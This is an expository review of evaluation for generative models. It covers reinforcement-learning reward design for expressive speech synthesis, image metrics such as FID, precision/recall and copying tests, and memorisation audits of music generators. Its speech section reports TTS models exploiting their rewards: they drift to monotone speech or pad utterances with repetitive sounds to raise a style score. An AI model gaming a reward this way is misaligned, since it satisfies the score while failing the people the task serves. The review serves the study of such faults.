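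Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, showed that listeners can dislike the result of such tuning. They trained a language model that generates speech tokens on 36,000 hours of Korean, then on 18 hours of one woman's side of customer calls. Next they used reinforcement learning, which favoured readings that scored above the average of a group generated for the same text. The reward was

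R = 1 / (0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_ℓ)

U_c starts at 1 and falls as a speech recogniser gets more characters wrong. U_ℓ falls as the recogniser assigns the text a lower probability. The formula has no term for lively pitch, so monotone speech can score very well.

The researchers tested the models on 50 call-centre sentences. In 596 blind comparisons, 27 people chose the reading with the more natural pitch and flow. The researchers used these votes to calculate an Elo rating for each system, as in chess.

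| Model | Character errors | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.90% | 1150.1 |
| Intelligibility reward | 2.20% | 753.7 |
| The same, plus a reward for similarity to the speaker | 42.63% | 878.7 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1096.5 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190.1 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064.2 |

Tuning reduced character errors by a quarter, but the model's rating fell by 396 points. On the usual Elo scale, listeners would prefer the untuned model in about 91% of direct comparisons. The tuned model's speech also had a narrower pitch range. This is a different loss from the one Yang and colleagues measured, since a system can vary its pitch within a sentence and still read that sentence the same way every time.

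Adding a reward for sounding like the original speaker raised the error rate to 42.63%, and the model often failed to end its utterances.

Shin and colleagues then started again from the untuned model and tuned it with DPO on human judgments. In each round, the current model generated new readings, people chose the better reading in each of 200 pairs, and the researchers tuned the model on those pairs alone. Only the model from the second round beat the untuned one, and its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. That lead could be chance, because the study rated nine systems with about 130 comparisons each. The evidence that the intelligibility reward harmed the model is much stronger than the evidence that tuning on human preferences improved it.

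### Rewarding expression

In 2026 several groups tried to include expressiveness in the reward. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to speak lines from Chinese television dramas in character. To score style, a large model of speech and text is given the line, the generated reading and the line again. The score is the average log-probability the model assigns to the actor's real recording as the continuation, which should be higher if the generated reading has a similar style.

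The full reward is the style score plus a constant, minus ten times the character error rate, and is zero if the error rate exceeds 20%. Forty-eight listeners rated how well the speech fitted the role on a scale from 0.5 to 5.

| Reward | Character errors | Listener score |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 3.3% | 3.18 |
| Errors only | 0.8% | 2.33 |
| Style only | 61.1% | 1.15 |
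| Both | 1.1% | 3.58 |

Rewarding accuracy alone also made the speech flatter with a different language and model. Rewarding style alone produced gibberish, because the model learned to raise its score by adding repetitive sounds at the end of utterances. Real speech scored 4.46. The reward uses one actor's reading as the target, so a good reading in a different style may get a lower reward.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a different judge in *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*. They noticed that a cloned voice also picks up the speaking style of the recording it is cloned from. Listeners preferred speech generated from a lively recording in 76% of comparisons, and speech generated from a flat recording of the same person in 19%.

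The researchers tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS with DPO and then with reinforcement learning, using rewards for prosody, sound quality, accuracy and similarity to the speaker. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the prosody. In the last stage, they trained the model to speak from a flat recording as it would from a lively one.

Its score for emotion on an automatic benchmark rose from 18.5 to 81.2. Listeners' ratings of its prosody rose less, from 3.45 to 3.95 out of 5, and their ratings of its similarity to the speaker fell from 4.00 to 3.80. Gemini agreed with people on which of two readings was better in 80% of pairs. It is much less reliable at judging variety. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.27 between its ratings and listeners' ratings of how much two readings differed. Hu and colleagues did not compare repeated readings of a sentence, so a model that gave the same lively reading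 every time could still do well in their tests.

*VoiceTTA* (2026) instead rewards speech whose pitch and loudness vary as much as those of the recording. The reward falls if the speech is flatter or livelier than the recording. This prevents a collapse into monotone when the speaker is expressive, but the reward would still favour flat speech if the recording were flat.

EmphTTS, by Li and colleagues, aims to stress the words that the user marks. Reinforcement learning trains only a small network that samples the length of the utterance, with a reward that combines correct emphasis, accuracy and similarity to the speaker. The speech network stays frozen, so the reward cannot train it to speak in a monotone.

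On a test of emphasis, the tuned system scored 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.67 before the reward and 0.70 when it calculated the length from the recording's speaking rate. Listeners clearly preferred its emphasis to the emphasis of the version before the reward, by 44% to 30%. They preferred it to the version with the calculated length by only 36% to 33%, which is too close to show an improvement.

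## Tests for averages, missing kinds, copies and blends

People who rate single clips can hear a muffled or monotone voice, but they cannot tell from one good clip whether the system never produces some other kind of reading, or whether the clip repeats a training example. To find those faults, researchers compare a set of outputs with a set of real data. The two-cluster numbers from the first section are useful for trying out such tests because we know what is wrong with each generator.

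Suppose the training set contains 1,000 of these numbers, 500 from the cluster at −1 and 500 from the cluster at +1. Six generators each produce 1,000 numbers:

- The *averager* always returns 0.
- The *single-cluster generator* draws correctly from the cluster at +1 and never produces anything near −1.
- The *copier* returns the 1,000 training numbers in random order.
- The *wide curve* draws from one bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.005.
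- The *blender* picks two neighbouring training numbers and returns their midpoint.
- The *correct sampler* draws fresh numbers from the true distribution.

### The Fréchet distance

The usual score for image generators is FID, the Fréchet inception distance. A pretrained classifier called Inception turns every real and generated image into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. A program then fits one bell curve to the real embeddings and another to the generated ones, and computes the distance between the two curves. FAD, the audio version, does the same with embeddings of sound. For curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, which describe how the numbers vary together, the distance is

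‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. For single numbers this reduces to

(difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)²

The two-cluster data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.005. The averager has the right mean but no spread, so it scores 1.005², or 1.01. The single-cluster generator scores 1² + 0.905², or 1.82, which is worse, although all of its outputs are realistic and none of the averager's are. The copier and the wide curve both score 0, even though 71% of the wide curve's outputs lie more than 0.3 from both cluster centres. The formula uses only the mean and standard deviation, which are the same for the wide curve and the two-cluster data.

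*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of two-dimensional points, each arranged as a pentagon. The pentagons clearly differ, but their means and covariances match, so the distance is 0.

They also scored real photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, against the full set of 1.2 million. A random 10,000 photographs scored 4.13, 30,000 scored 1.37 and 50,000 scored 0.85. Each score multiplied by the number of photographs is between 41,000 and 42,500, so almost all of the score came from the sample size. By that rule, 100,000 real photographs would score about 0.42. Two generators trained with a Fréchet loss scored 0.39 on 100,000 images. At that level FID no longer separates generated images from real ones, and a difference of a few tenths between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

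### Precision and recall

A single score also hides which fault a model has. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, split the question in two. *Precision* is the share of generated images that look realistic, and *recall* is the share of real images that the generator could have produced. The calculation has four steps:

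1. Turn equal numbers of real and generated images into embeddings. The researchers used 50,000 of each.
2. Draw a ball around every real embedding that just reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Together the balls approximate the region that real images occupy.
3. Count the generated embeddings that fall inside at least one ball. Their share is the precision.
4. Draw balls around the generated embeddings in the same way and count the real ones inside them. Their share is the recall.

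For single numbers, the balls are intervals. The averager scores 0 on both measures because its output, 0, lies far outside the real intervals and its own intervals have no width. The single-cluster generator has a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.49. The wide curve has a precision of only about 0.34 but a recall of 0.98. The two measures therefore distinguish three faults that the Fréchet distance mixed up or missed.

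The correct sampler scores 0.98 on both, because about one fresh number in 64 falls into a gap between intervals. The copier scores higher, with 1.00 on both.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested four versions of a face generator. One produced good faces with limited variety, and another produced faces that nearly all had visible faults. These two had almost the same FID, but their precision differed. The team also tested another generator on single ImageNet classes. For lemons and broccoli, its FID was good but its recall was very low. Pictures of lemons do not differ much from one another, so a generator can miss most of their variety and still produce pictures close to the average lemon.

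Recall depends on whether any outputs fall near each real example, but very little on how many do. Suppose a generator draws 99% of its numbers from the cluster at +1 and 1% from the cluster at −1. Ten outputs near −1 have intervals wide enough to cover almost the whole cluster, so recall stays above 0.9. The Fréchet distance is 1.57, which does show the imbalance. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) found the same problem with recall for handwritten digits in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*. They gradually replaced the digits 1 to 9 with zeros, and an earlier version of precision and recall did not change until only zeros were left.

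Their own measures, α-precision and β-recall, depend on how typical the examples are. α-precision is the share of outputs that fall in the region holding the most typical fraction α of the real data. If the two distributions match, that share should equal α for every α, so half of the outputs should fall in the most typical half and a tenth in the most typical tenth. In the digit test, β-recall fell steadily as the share of zeros grew.

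*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme example, in which a generator outputs only the two training numbers that lie farthest apart, say −1.3 and +1.3. The test draws a ball around each output that reaches its nearest neighbour. Each ball reaches the other number, so the two balls cover all the data, and precision and recall are both 1.

### Comparing outputs with held-out data

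Neither precision nor recall counts copying as a fault. To detect it, a developer needs to know how close to the training data an honest output would be. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, take that yardstick from *held-out data*, real examples that the model did not train on. Their test works as follows:

1. For each generated example, measure the distance to the nearest training example.
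2. Do the same for each held-out example.
3. Compare every generated example with every held-out one, and count the pairs in which the generated example is farther from the training data.

A correct sampler should win about half of these comparisons. A much lower share means that the outputs lie too close to the training data, and a much higher one means that they lie too far away. With m generated and n held-out examples and a count of U, the test score is

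z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

which behaves like a draw from a standard bell curve if nothing is wrong. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the copier has U = 0 and z = −38.7.

Rare copying is much harder to find this way. A generator that copies 10% of the time and otherwise samples correctly has a share of 0.45 and a z of −3.9, which is still clear evidence of copying. If it copies 1% of the time, z is −0.4, which could easily be chance. The copies that Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion were far rarer than 1%, and only a targeted search could have found them.

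Faults in different places can also cancel. Suppose a generator copies the numbers near −1 and misses those near +1 by a wide margin. It loses every comparison in one cluster and wins every one in the other, so its overall share is one half. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into groups of similar examples and test each group separately. Here the groups score about −27 and +27. Their summary statistic is a weighted average of the group scores, which would again be 0, so the separate scores are needed to see the faults. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) adds that a model could copy in regions that no such grouping would find. The method in that paper is guaranteed to detect copying if there are enough data.

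The amount of held-out data limits how fine the groups can be. When Meehan and colleagues tested the image generator BigGAN, they had 50 held-out images per class, enough for only three groups. At nearly every setting, the generator's images were closer to the training images than the held-out images were. In a toy experiment on two-dimensional data, they made a generator copy more and more exactly, but the Fréchet distance and a precision-recall curve hardly changed.

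The test can also raise a false alarm. A generator with the right two centres but a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.1 copies nothing, yet it gets a z of about −6. This is because its outputs all fall in the crowded middle of each cluster, where some training number is always close.

### Authenticity

Alaa and colleagues use a simpler rule that needs no held-out data. For each output, they find the nearest training example. If the output is closer to that example than any other training example is, they call the output unauthentic. A model's *authenticity* is the share of its outputs that pass this test.

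The copier scores 0 for authenticity, as it should, but a correct sampler scores only about 0.33 on the two-cluster data. A fresh number fails the test whenever it and its nearest training number are each other's nearest neighbours, which happens two times in three for numbers scattered along a line. In many dimensions, it still happens about half the time for evenly scattered points. Alaa and colleagues' derivation assumes that the chance of failing shrinks to zero as the training set grows. They take an authenticity of 0.4 in synthetic patient records as a sign that 60% of patients might have personal information exposed. That interpretation is too alarming, since a harmless generator could score about the same. The score becomes meaningful if a developer also computes it for held-out data.

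Large differences between models are still informative. In a 2020 competition, 16 teams generated intensive-care records, and judges scored the records by how well prediction models trained on them worked. The winning entry added noise to real patients' data. Alaa and colleagues found that this entry did well on precision and recall but was among the least authentic.

The table gives approximate scores for the six generators. The copying test column shows the share of comparisons in which the output is farther from the training data than a held-out number is.

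| Generator | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall | Copying test | Authenticity | Fault shows in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averager | 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Fréchet distance, precision, recall, copying test |
| Single cluster | 1.82 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Fréchet distance, recall |
| Copier | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | Copying test, authenticity |
| Wide curve | 0 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 | Precision, copying test |
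| Blender | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | None |
| Correct sampler | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.33 | No fault |

The blender passes every test in one dimension, where the midpoint of two neighbouring numbers is, on average, exactly as far from the training data as a fresh number is. In the many dimensions of an image embedding, the midpoint between an example and its nearest neighbour is half as far from the example as the neighbour is, while a fresh example is usually about as far away as the neighbour. Both copying tests would therefore flag the midpoint.

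A patch mosaic, which takes its sky from one photograph and its trees from another, may be far from every complete training image and so pass as new. The tests here compare whole examples, so checking for mosaics requires patch-by-patch comparison or a removal experiment like Dai and Gifford's.

### Overlap in text

Text allows a more direct search for copies, because a program can look for runs of identical words. It cuts an output into overlapping windows of, say, eight words and counts how many occur in the training corpus. It can also report the longest matching run.

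Short windows match by chance, since phrases such as "at the end of the" are common. Longer windows can miss copied passages that have been slightly edited. An output of 100 words has 93 windows of eight words. If it contains a copied passage of 20 words, 13 of the windows match. Changing only the tenth word of the passage cuts this to 5, and changing every eighth word cuts it to none, though a reader would still recognise the passage. Quotations, legal formulas and song titles also match without any fault in the model. As with images, a fair baseline is the overlap between the corpus and new text written by people.

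Other measures for text resemble FID or precision and recall. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes one, MAUVE, as lying between the two, and uses its own pair of measures to assess training data for language models. A model that recited its training data would do well on any such comparison, so a separate search is needed for passages shared with that data.

### Recognising a conditional mean

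A model trained with squared error gives one output per input, and its developer faces a practical question. Is the remaining error a weakness of the model, or has the model reached the conditional mean, so that the rest is variation among correct answers? Chen offers a procedure for telling these apart:

1. Run the model on fresh data and compute the *residuals*, each correct answer minus the prediction.
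2. Choose patterns in the input that the model could not have represented. For a polynomial of degree 9, these are polynomials of higher degree.
3. For each pattern ψ, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, compute e = (average of residual × ψ)² / (average squared residual). This is the share of the remaining error that adding the pattern would remove.
4. Add richer patterns and repeat. If no pattern ever exceeds a small tolerance, such as 1%, treat the model as having reached the conditional mean.

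On the wavy two-branch data from the first section, one pattern would have removed 43% of the error of a degree-2 polynomial, while no pattern would have removed more than about 0.1% of the error of a degree-9 polynomial. The degree-9 polynomial's average squared residual was 0.296, and the true variance of the answers was 0.295, so the procedure also gave a good estimate of the error that no model can avoid.

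Chen used a share of the error rather than statistical significance because a large enough sample makes even a trivial pattern significant. What to do next depends on two answers:

| | Remaining error is acceptable | Remaining error is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Some pattern remains | Improving the model is optional | Improve the model or collect more data |
| No pattern remains | Stop | Change the training objective |

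The averager belongs in the bottom right cell. Its residuals are near −1 and +1 in equal numbers, so they average 0, and the only thing left to correct is the objective. A model that always returns +1 has residuals that average −1, and adding −1 to its output would halve its mean squared error.

The dangerous mistake is to stop too early because the chosen patterns miss the remaining structure. In the Lorenz–96 weather-like equations, where nobody can write down the true variance, Chen found that the largest e fell from 0.193 to 0.047 to 0.0034 as the polynomial degree rose from 1 to 2 to 3. About 26% of the variance remained. It can't be predicted from the three neighbouring variables the model received, though a model with more inputs might predict some of it.

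### The choice of embedding

All the image scores depend on distances between embeddings, so they are only as good as the network that makes the embeddings. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested this with more than 1,000 paid participants, who gave 207,000 judgments on whether an image was real or generated. The generated images came from 41 models trained on four data sets.

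Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the data sets and tied with GANs on the fourth, but FID often ranked GANs higher. The researchers traced this to FID's Inception network, which learned to sort photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes. On portraits, the regions that most affected FID were typically outside the face. When they replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large and varied set of images, the Fréchet distance agreed much better with people's judgments.

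Even with the better network, models with high precision did not always produce images that people took for real. Averages over a whole data set can also hide a loss of variety within each class. Stein and colleagues compared a diffusion model with and without strong guidance, using the Vendi score, which roughly counts the effectively different images in a set. Guidance clearly made the images within a class more alike, but with most embeddings it raised the score for all classes together.

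Their most damaging result is that the copying tests hardly responded to a change of reference data. They computed authenticity and Meehan and colleagues' statistic for models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, then recomputed both using a test set the models had not been trained on in place of the training set. The scores hardly changed, although they should have changed sharply for models that copy. Stein and colleagues suspect that authenticity mostly reflects how realistic the images are, and that the other statistic mostly reflects a shrunken range of outputs, as with the narrowed clusters above.

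They recommend searching for copies directly with the neighbour-based distance that Carlini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, although this takes manual work and tuning. The search found pixel-level copies from most of the CIFAR-10 models but no conclusive ones from models trained on the three larger data sets.

### Do any of the measures work?

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that every current measure of fidelity (realism) and diversity is flawed. They tested six pairs of measures, including α-precision and β-recall, which two of the three authors had worked on. They built artificial data sets in which the right answer is obvious and wrote down in advance what a sound measure should do.

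One check matches the wide-curve example here. The data come from two bell curves, and the generator is a single broad one. As the two clusters moved apart, all six fidelity measures correctly fell, but all six diversity measures failed the check. The researchers would have accepted a steady diversity score, because the broad curve covers both clusters, or a falling one, because it puts little probability on them, but each measure had to behave consistently as the number of dimensions changed.

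When one dimension out of many was completely wrong, no measure met all the criteria, and only α-precision and β-recall came close. Many scores changed with the size of the data set, even at around 10,000 examples. Some bad models scored about 200 on density, a measure on which a perfect model scores about 1. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these scores may help rank models but cannot show that a model is good.

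The researchers argue that a measure that fails on these toy distributions is unlikely to do better on real images, even if the two look nothing alike, because real data probably combine several of the difficulties at once. That is a fair reason to trust such a measure less in general, but it can still be useful for a fault it does detect. The researchers themselves still recommend precision and two probabilistic variants for finding missing or invented modes.

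Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, tried to fix the measures. Density, which *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) introduced, scores each output by how many of the balls drawn around real examples contain it. In their example, two good outputs score 1.5 each and a bad one scores 0, so the average is a perfect 1. Limiting each output's score to 1 lowers the average to 0.67, which matches the one bad output in three. They also limit the size of the balls and rescale the results, so that a score of 0.8 means the set is as good as one with 80% good examples and 20% bad ones. They report good results on Räisä and colleagues' checks. Because they calibrate realism on the real data, a model that copies real examples would still score about 1.

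In November 2026, Vashist and colleagues proposed measures of realism and coverage that don't use balls. Their *Chamfer* measures are the average distance from each output to the nearest real example, for realism, and from each real example to the nearest output, for coverage. Smaller is better for both. On the two-cluster data, the wide curve has a realism distance of about 0.28, hundreds of times that of the correct sampler, and a coverage distance of almost 0. The single-cluster generator has the opposite pattern, with a coverage distance of about 0.85.

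The researchers added noise to encoded versions of 5,000 photographs, which made the images visibly worse. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at every noise level, while both Chamfer distances rose steadily. Each damaged picture was close to its original, so the experiment also shows that precision and recall do not penalize noisy copies.

Among trained models, StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, had similar FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92. StyleGAN-XL had the larger coverage distance, 62.6 against 53.9, which fits the reputation of GANs for missing part of the data. Several fast models with lower FIDs than DiT-XL/2 were worse on both distances.

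Chamfer distances have no natural scale, so they need a reference score from real data. A model that copies would get a perfect 0 on both, so the distances also need a separate search for copies. *CADMA* (2026), another new proposal, also evaluates recall on its own instead of combining it into one score.

### An order of checks

Since each test misses some fault, the order matters mainly for saving effort. Cheap checks that can end the investigation should come first.

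1. Generate 20 or more outputs from the same input, changing only the random seed, and look at or listen to them side by side. Blurred or flat outputs suggest averaging, and near-identical ones suggest collapse. The birthday test and the edit distance for speech turn this into a number.
2. If the model gives only one output per input, apply Chen's procedure before enlarging the network.
3. Score a held-out set of real data with every measure, using the same embedding and the same number of examples. Treat that result, and not 0 or 1, as the target.
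4. Compute precision and recall, or the two Chamfer distances, next to the Fréchet distance. Use an embedding that agrees with people's judgments for this kind of data.
5. Repeat the scores for each class, prompt or speaker, because a good total can hide a class with almost no variety.
6. Search for the nearest training example to each output and compare the distances with those of held-out data. Start with duplicated and unusual training examples, which models copy most often. For text, count shared passages, and for music, use detectors that compare melodies as well as sound.
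7. Have a person inspect the closest matches, since a program cannot decide alone whether two pictures of blue sky are a copy.

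## Music generators checked against their training recordings

A program can find copied text by looking for runs of identical words, but a copied tune may share no notes with the original. Suppose a melody goes C, D, E, C. Music software numbers notes by semitone, so these are 60, 62, 64 and 60. Two semitones higher, the same melody is 62, 64, 66 and 62, and a position-by-position comparison finds no match. The steps between the notes are still +2, +2 and −4, so a listener still recognises the tune. Playing it faster, or on a saxophone instead of a piano, also changes nearly every number in the audio file.

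A music generator can copy the sound of a particular recording or only the composition. Some systems reproduce compositions on purpose. *YuE2* (2026) presents a song generator that makes cover versions in a new style. Its developers tested it on 948 works by using each cover as a search query for other performances of the same work. Copying a composition without a licence can be unlawful, as a Munich court held in July 2026 in a case about six compositions and the song generator Suno. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying, because many songs share stock chord progressions.

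Audits use two kinds of automatic measure. The first uses general audio embeddings, which are close together when recordings sound alike. CLAP, a network trained to match sounds with written descriptions, produces embeddings of this kind. The second uses a *version-identification model*, which is trained on different performances of the same works. Its embeddings should be close together when recordings share a composition, even if the key, speed or instruments differ.

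### What the developers checked

Few developers test for memorisation, as Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) point out in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*. Of the 105 entries in the tutorial's comparison tables, 43 have training data from undisclosed, in-house or web sources, so outsiders often cannot run the tests themselves.

Three well-known audits, including *Jukebox* (2020), compared each output only with the recording it started from. For *Jukebox*, OpenAI researchers trained a model on 1.2 million songs and had it sing lyrics from the training set in the original artist's style. Drum lines, bass lines or melodic intervals sometimes echoed the original, but the researchers heard no output noticeably similar to it. They also gave the model 12 seconds of existing songs to continue. The model was more likely to imitate the original tune and rhythm when the excerpt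 contained singing. Even the closest continuations turned into new material after about 30 seconds. These findings are the developers' own impressions rather than measurements.

*MusicLM* (2023) tested how often Google's music generator reproduced its training recordings. The system represents the overall course of the music as tokens, 25 per second. The researchers gave it a short code summarising a training recording, plus up to ten seconds of the recording, and had it generate the next five seconds by always choosing the most likely token. All 125 tokens matched the original in fewer than 0.2% of cases. This is a strict criterion, since a model that got each token right 99% of the time would meet it in only 28% of cases.

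The researchers therefore added a looser test, which compares how often each token occurs in the two passages and allows for tokens that sound alike. They set its threshold so that fewer than one in 10,000 deliberately mismatched pairs would pass. It found more matches, even when the model received none of the recording's tokens. The closest matches were monotonous passages with an entropy of about 1 bit, equivalent to two equally common tokens. An average passage had 4.6 bits, equivalent to about 24.

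*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023) reports a similar test of Meta's MusicGen on 20,000 training recordings. A five-second continuation counted as a partial match if at least 80% of its 250 tokens were the same as in the original. Because tokens were compared position by position, a copy that started a fiftieth of a second late could fail.

Continuation tests cannot detect copying from a recording other than the one being continued. In *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024), which introduced Stable Audio 2, Stability AI's researchers used CLAP to compare outputs with all 806,284 training files. They first identified 5,566 files that occurred more than once, since these were the most likely to be copied. They then generated music from the captions of those files and from 586 captions outside the training set, listened to the 50 outputs closest to any training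 file, and found no copies.

*Stable Audio Open* (2024) repeated the search over 486,492 recordings, using captions from 4,549 duplicated recordings and 11,000 random ones. The only close matches were simple sounds, such as a storm or a 1,000 Hz tone, which leave little room for difference. Both searches covered the whole training set, but listeners heard only the recordings CLAP ranked highest, and CLAP may give a low rank to a copied tune played on different instruments.

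*YuE* (2025), an earlier paper from the same project as YuE2, used a better measure on a much smaller set. The researchers gave the model a 30-second excerpt and the original lyrics from each of 1,200 training examples, then used the cover-song model ByteCover2 to compare each output with its source. The similarity scores were well below those of known cover versions, and the researchers concluded that the model does not copy extensively.

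Their statistics would have made copying hard to see, however. They scored every output against every example, 1.44 million pairs in all, and analysed the top 1%, or 14,400. Only 1,200 pairs consist of an output and its own source. Even if every output had been a copy, these pairs would have supplied at most one in twelve of the analysed scores, too few to move the median much.

| System | Compared with | Measure | People listened |
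|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | The song it started from | The ear | Yes |
| MusicLM | The recording it continued | Token matches | No |
| MusicGen | The recording it continued | Token matches | No |
| Stable Audio 2 | Whole training set | CLAP | Yes, 50 closest |
| Stable Audio Open | Whole training set | CLAP | Yes, closest 50 |
| YuE | 1,200 training examples | Cover-song model | No |

None of the six combined a search of the whole training set with a measure designed to recognise a composition. The search is simpler when a model generates notes instead of sound. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) extracts the melody of each generated song as a string of symbols and counts the edits needed to turn it into the melody of each training song. By its criterion, 5% of real songs counted as memorised, but none of the generated songs did.

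### Copying and the size of the training set

Researchers have studied how training-set size affects copying mainly for everyday sounds. In *Generation or Replication*, Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023) studied TANGO, a diffusion model trained on about 45,000 captioned clips of sounds such as sneezes and snoring. They also trained one version on 1,000 clips and another on 5,000, then generated one output for each training caption.

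The researchers scored each output's similarity to training clips in two ways, using CLAP and using a mel-spectrogram with only 16 frequency bands. A steady hum resembles almost everything, so they reduced each score by subtracting half the output's average similarity to its five nearest neighbours among 1,000 unrelated clips. They then checked the highest-scoring pairs by hand.

| Training clips | Pairs checked per measure | Confirmed by mel-spectrogram | Confirmed by CLAP |
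|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 178 | 31 | 28 |
| About 45,000 | 2,278 | About a dozen | Slightly fewer |

With 1,000 training clips, more than 90% of the outputs were almost identical to clips in the training set. With the full set, the researchers estimated a rate of 5 to 10 per 10,000. All three models trained for the same number of steps, so each clip in the smallest set was repeated about 45 times as often as each clip in the full set. The difference in copying rates therefore reflects repetition as well as the size of the training set.

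Bralios and colleagues conclude that the mel-spectrogram detects copies more reliably than CLAP. It did separate copies more clearly in the 1,000-clip model, but in the 5,000-clip model it found 31 confirmed copies against CLAP's 28, which is no real difference. Only two copies were on both lists. CLAP tended to find outputs with the same kind of sound as a training clip, while the spectrogram tended to find those with the same pattern of energy over time. Together they found 57 different copies, and there could be many more that both missed.

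The training set also contained 88 groups of duplicates, 257 clips in all, but the researchers found no output that reproduced any of these clips. Stable Diffusion did copy some of its training images, but most of those were repeated far more often than these clips, which averaged about three to a group.

The spectrogram's advantage may not hold for music. It has so few bands that neighbouring ones are roughly half an octave apart in the middle of a singer's range, so the measure hardly reflects which notes are playing.

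### An audit with confirmed copies

When an audit finds no copies, either there were none or the detector missed them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, tested detectors on copies that people had confirmed. Most of the researchers work for Neutune, a company in Seoul that makes both MixAudio, the generator in the study, and musicDNA, one of the detectors.

MixAudio produces *stems*, the separate instrument tracks of a piece of music. It takes no text. Each stem gets a prompt, a one- to two-second excerpt of a recording that sets its sound and playing style, and the model can also receive a *context*, a mix of the other stems that the new one should fit. The audit had four steps:

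1. The researchers generated 994 stems for melody instruments such as guitars and keyboards. Half used excerpts from tracks outside the training set, and half used the exact inputs that the model had received in training.
2. Four retrievers searched the training set for the stem closest to each output. Two of them, musicDNA and CLEWS, compare compositions, and the others, CLAP and MERT, are general audio embeddings. For outputs made from training inputs, the search left out the source track.
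3. Each retriever's threshold was its 25th-highest score among the 497 outputs from unseen tracks, so it flagged 5% of them. The same threshold then applied to the other half.
4. Three listeners compared each of the 171 flagged outputs with the stem it matched, without knowing which retriever had flagged it.

The unseen tracks serve as the baseline. The listeners confirmed 32 copies. The researchers also tried the token tests from the MusicGen and MusicLM audits on the same 171 outputs.

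| Detector | Confirmed copies found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| musicDNA | 29 | 30 |
| CLEWS | 22 | 38 |
| CLAP | 1 | 55 |
| MusicGen-style token test | 0 | 4 |
| MusicLM-style token test | 1 | At least 33 |

CLAP missed most of the copies. It mostly picked stems with a similar timbre, so it could match one guitar part to another with quite different notes. MERT also missed most of the copies. CLAP's failure casts doubt on the reassuring results for the two Stable Audio models, although those searches used a different procedure on different data.

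Thirty-one of the 32 copies traced to duplicate registrations. The company's catalogue contained some recordings twice, typically because a producer delivered a stem through an intermediary and later directly. When the prompt came from one registration, the search found the other. In these cases, the output may resemble the recording because the model followed its prompt or because it had memorised the recording, and a listener cannot tell which.

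The duplicates also affected the thresholds. Nine of the 25 "unseen" outputs that musicDNA flagged matched a second registration in the training set. Without those nine, only 16 of 488 outputs (about 3%) exceeded its threshold, so the test was stricter than the intended 5%.

Only one output copied a recording in a way its inputs did not explain. The copy appeared every time the researchers regenerated the output with eight different random seeds, but never without the context. A very specific input triggered this copy, much as a unique caption can for an image generator.

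Three of the paper's authors were the judges, which matters for borderline calls such as whether a shared chord progression is commonplace. They heard only flagged outputs, so copies that all four retrievers missed were not counted, and 29 out of 32 overstates the share of copies musicDNA would find overall. musicDNA and CLEWS also had an advantage over the token tests because they helped choose the outputs that people heard. The outputs included no bass, drums or vocals.

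The study shows that general embeddings can miss even near-identical recordings. But none of the confirmed copies had the same tune with a different sound, so the study doesn't cover the kind of copy that version identification is designed to find.

In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave the song generator ACE-Step 1.5 only the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs by 100 artists. They then used a version of CLEWS to find the original recordings closest to each output. The song that supplied the lyrics was among the ten closest for 5.5% of outputs, compared with 0.5% by chance. The figure was 2.2% when the model did not first write its own description of the song.

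In informal listening, the outputs that CLEWS matched resembled the originals in music and structure but often had a different voice or instruments, as they would if the model had copied the composition. The evidence is indirect because the model's training set is undocumented. Shared lyrics may also make two songs more alike even if the melody is new.

### Is the output specific or generic?

Similarity scores can also mislead when researchers want a high score, for example to show that a model follows its prompt. A model that always produced the same average guitar sound would score fairly well against every guitar prompt. Kim and colleagues check for this by measuring the similarity between an output and its own prompt, then subtracting the output's similarity to a prompt taken from an unrelated track.

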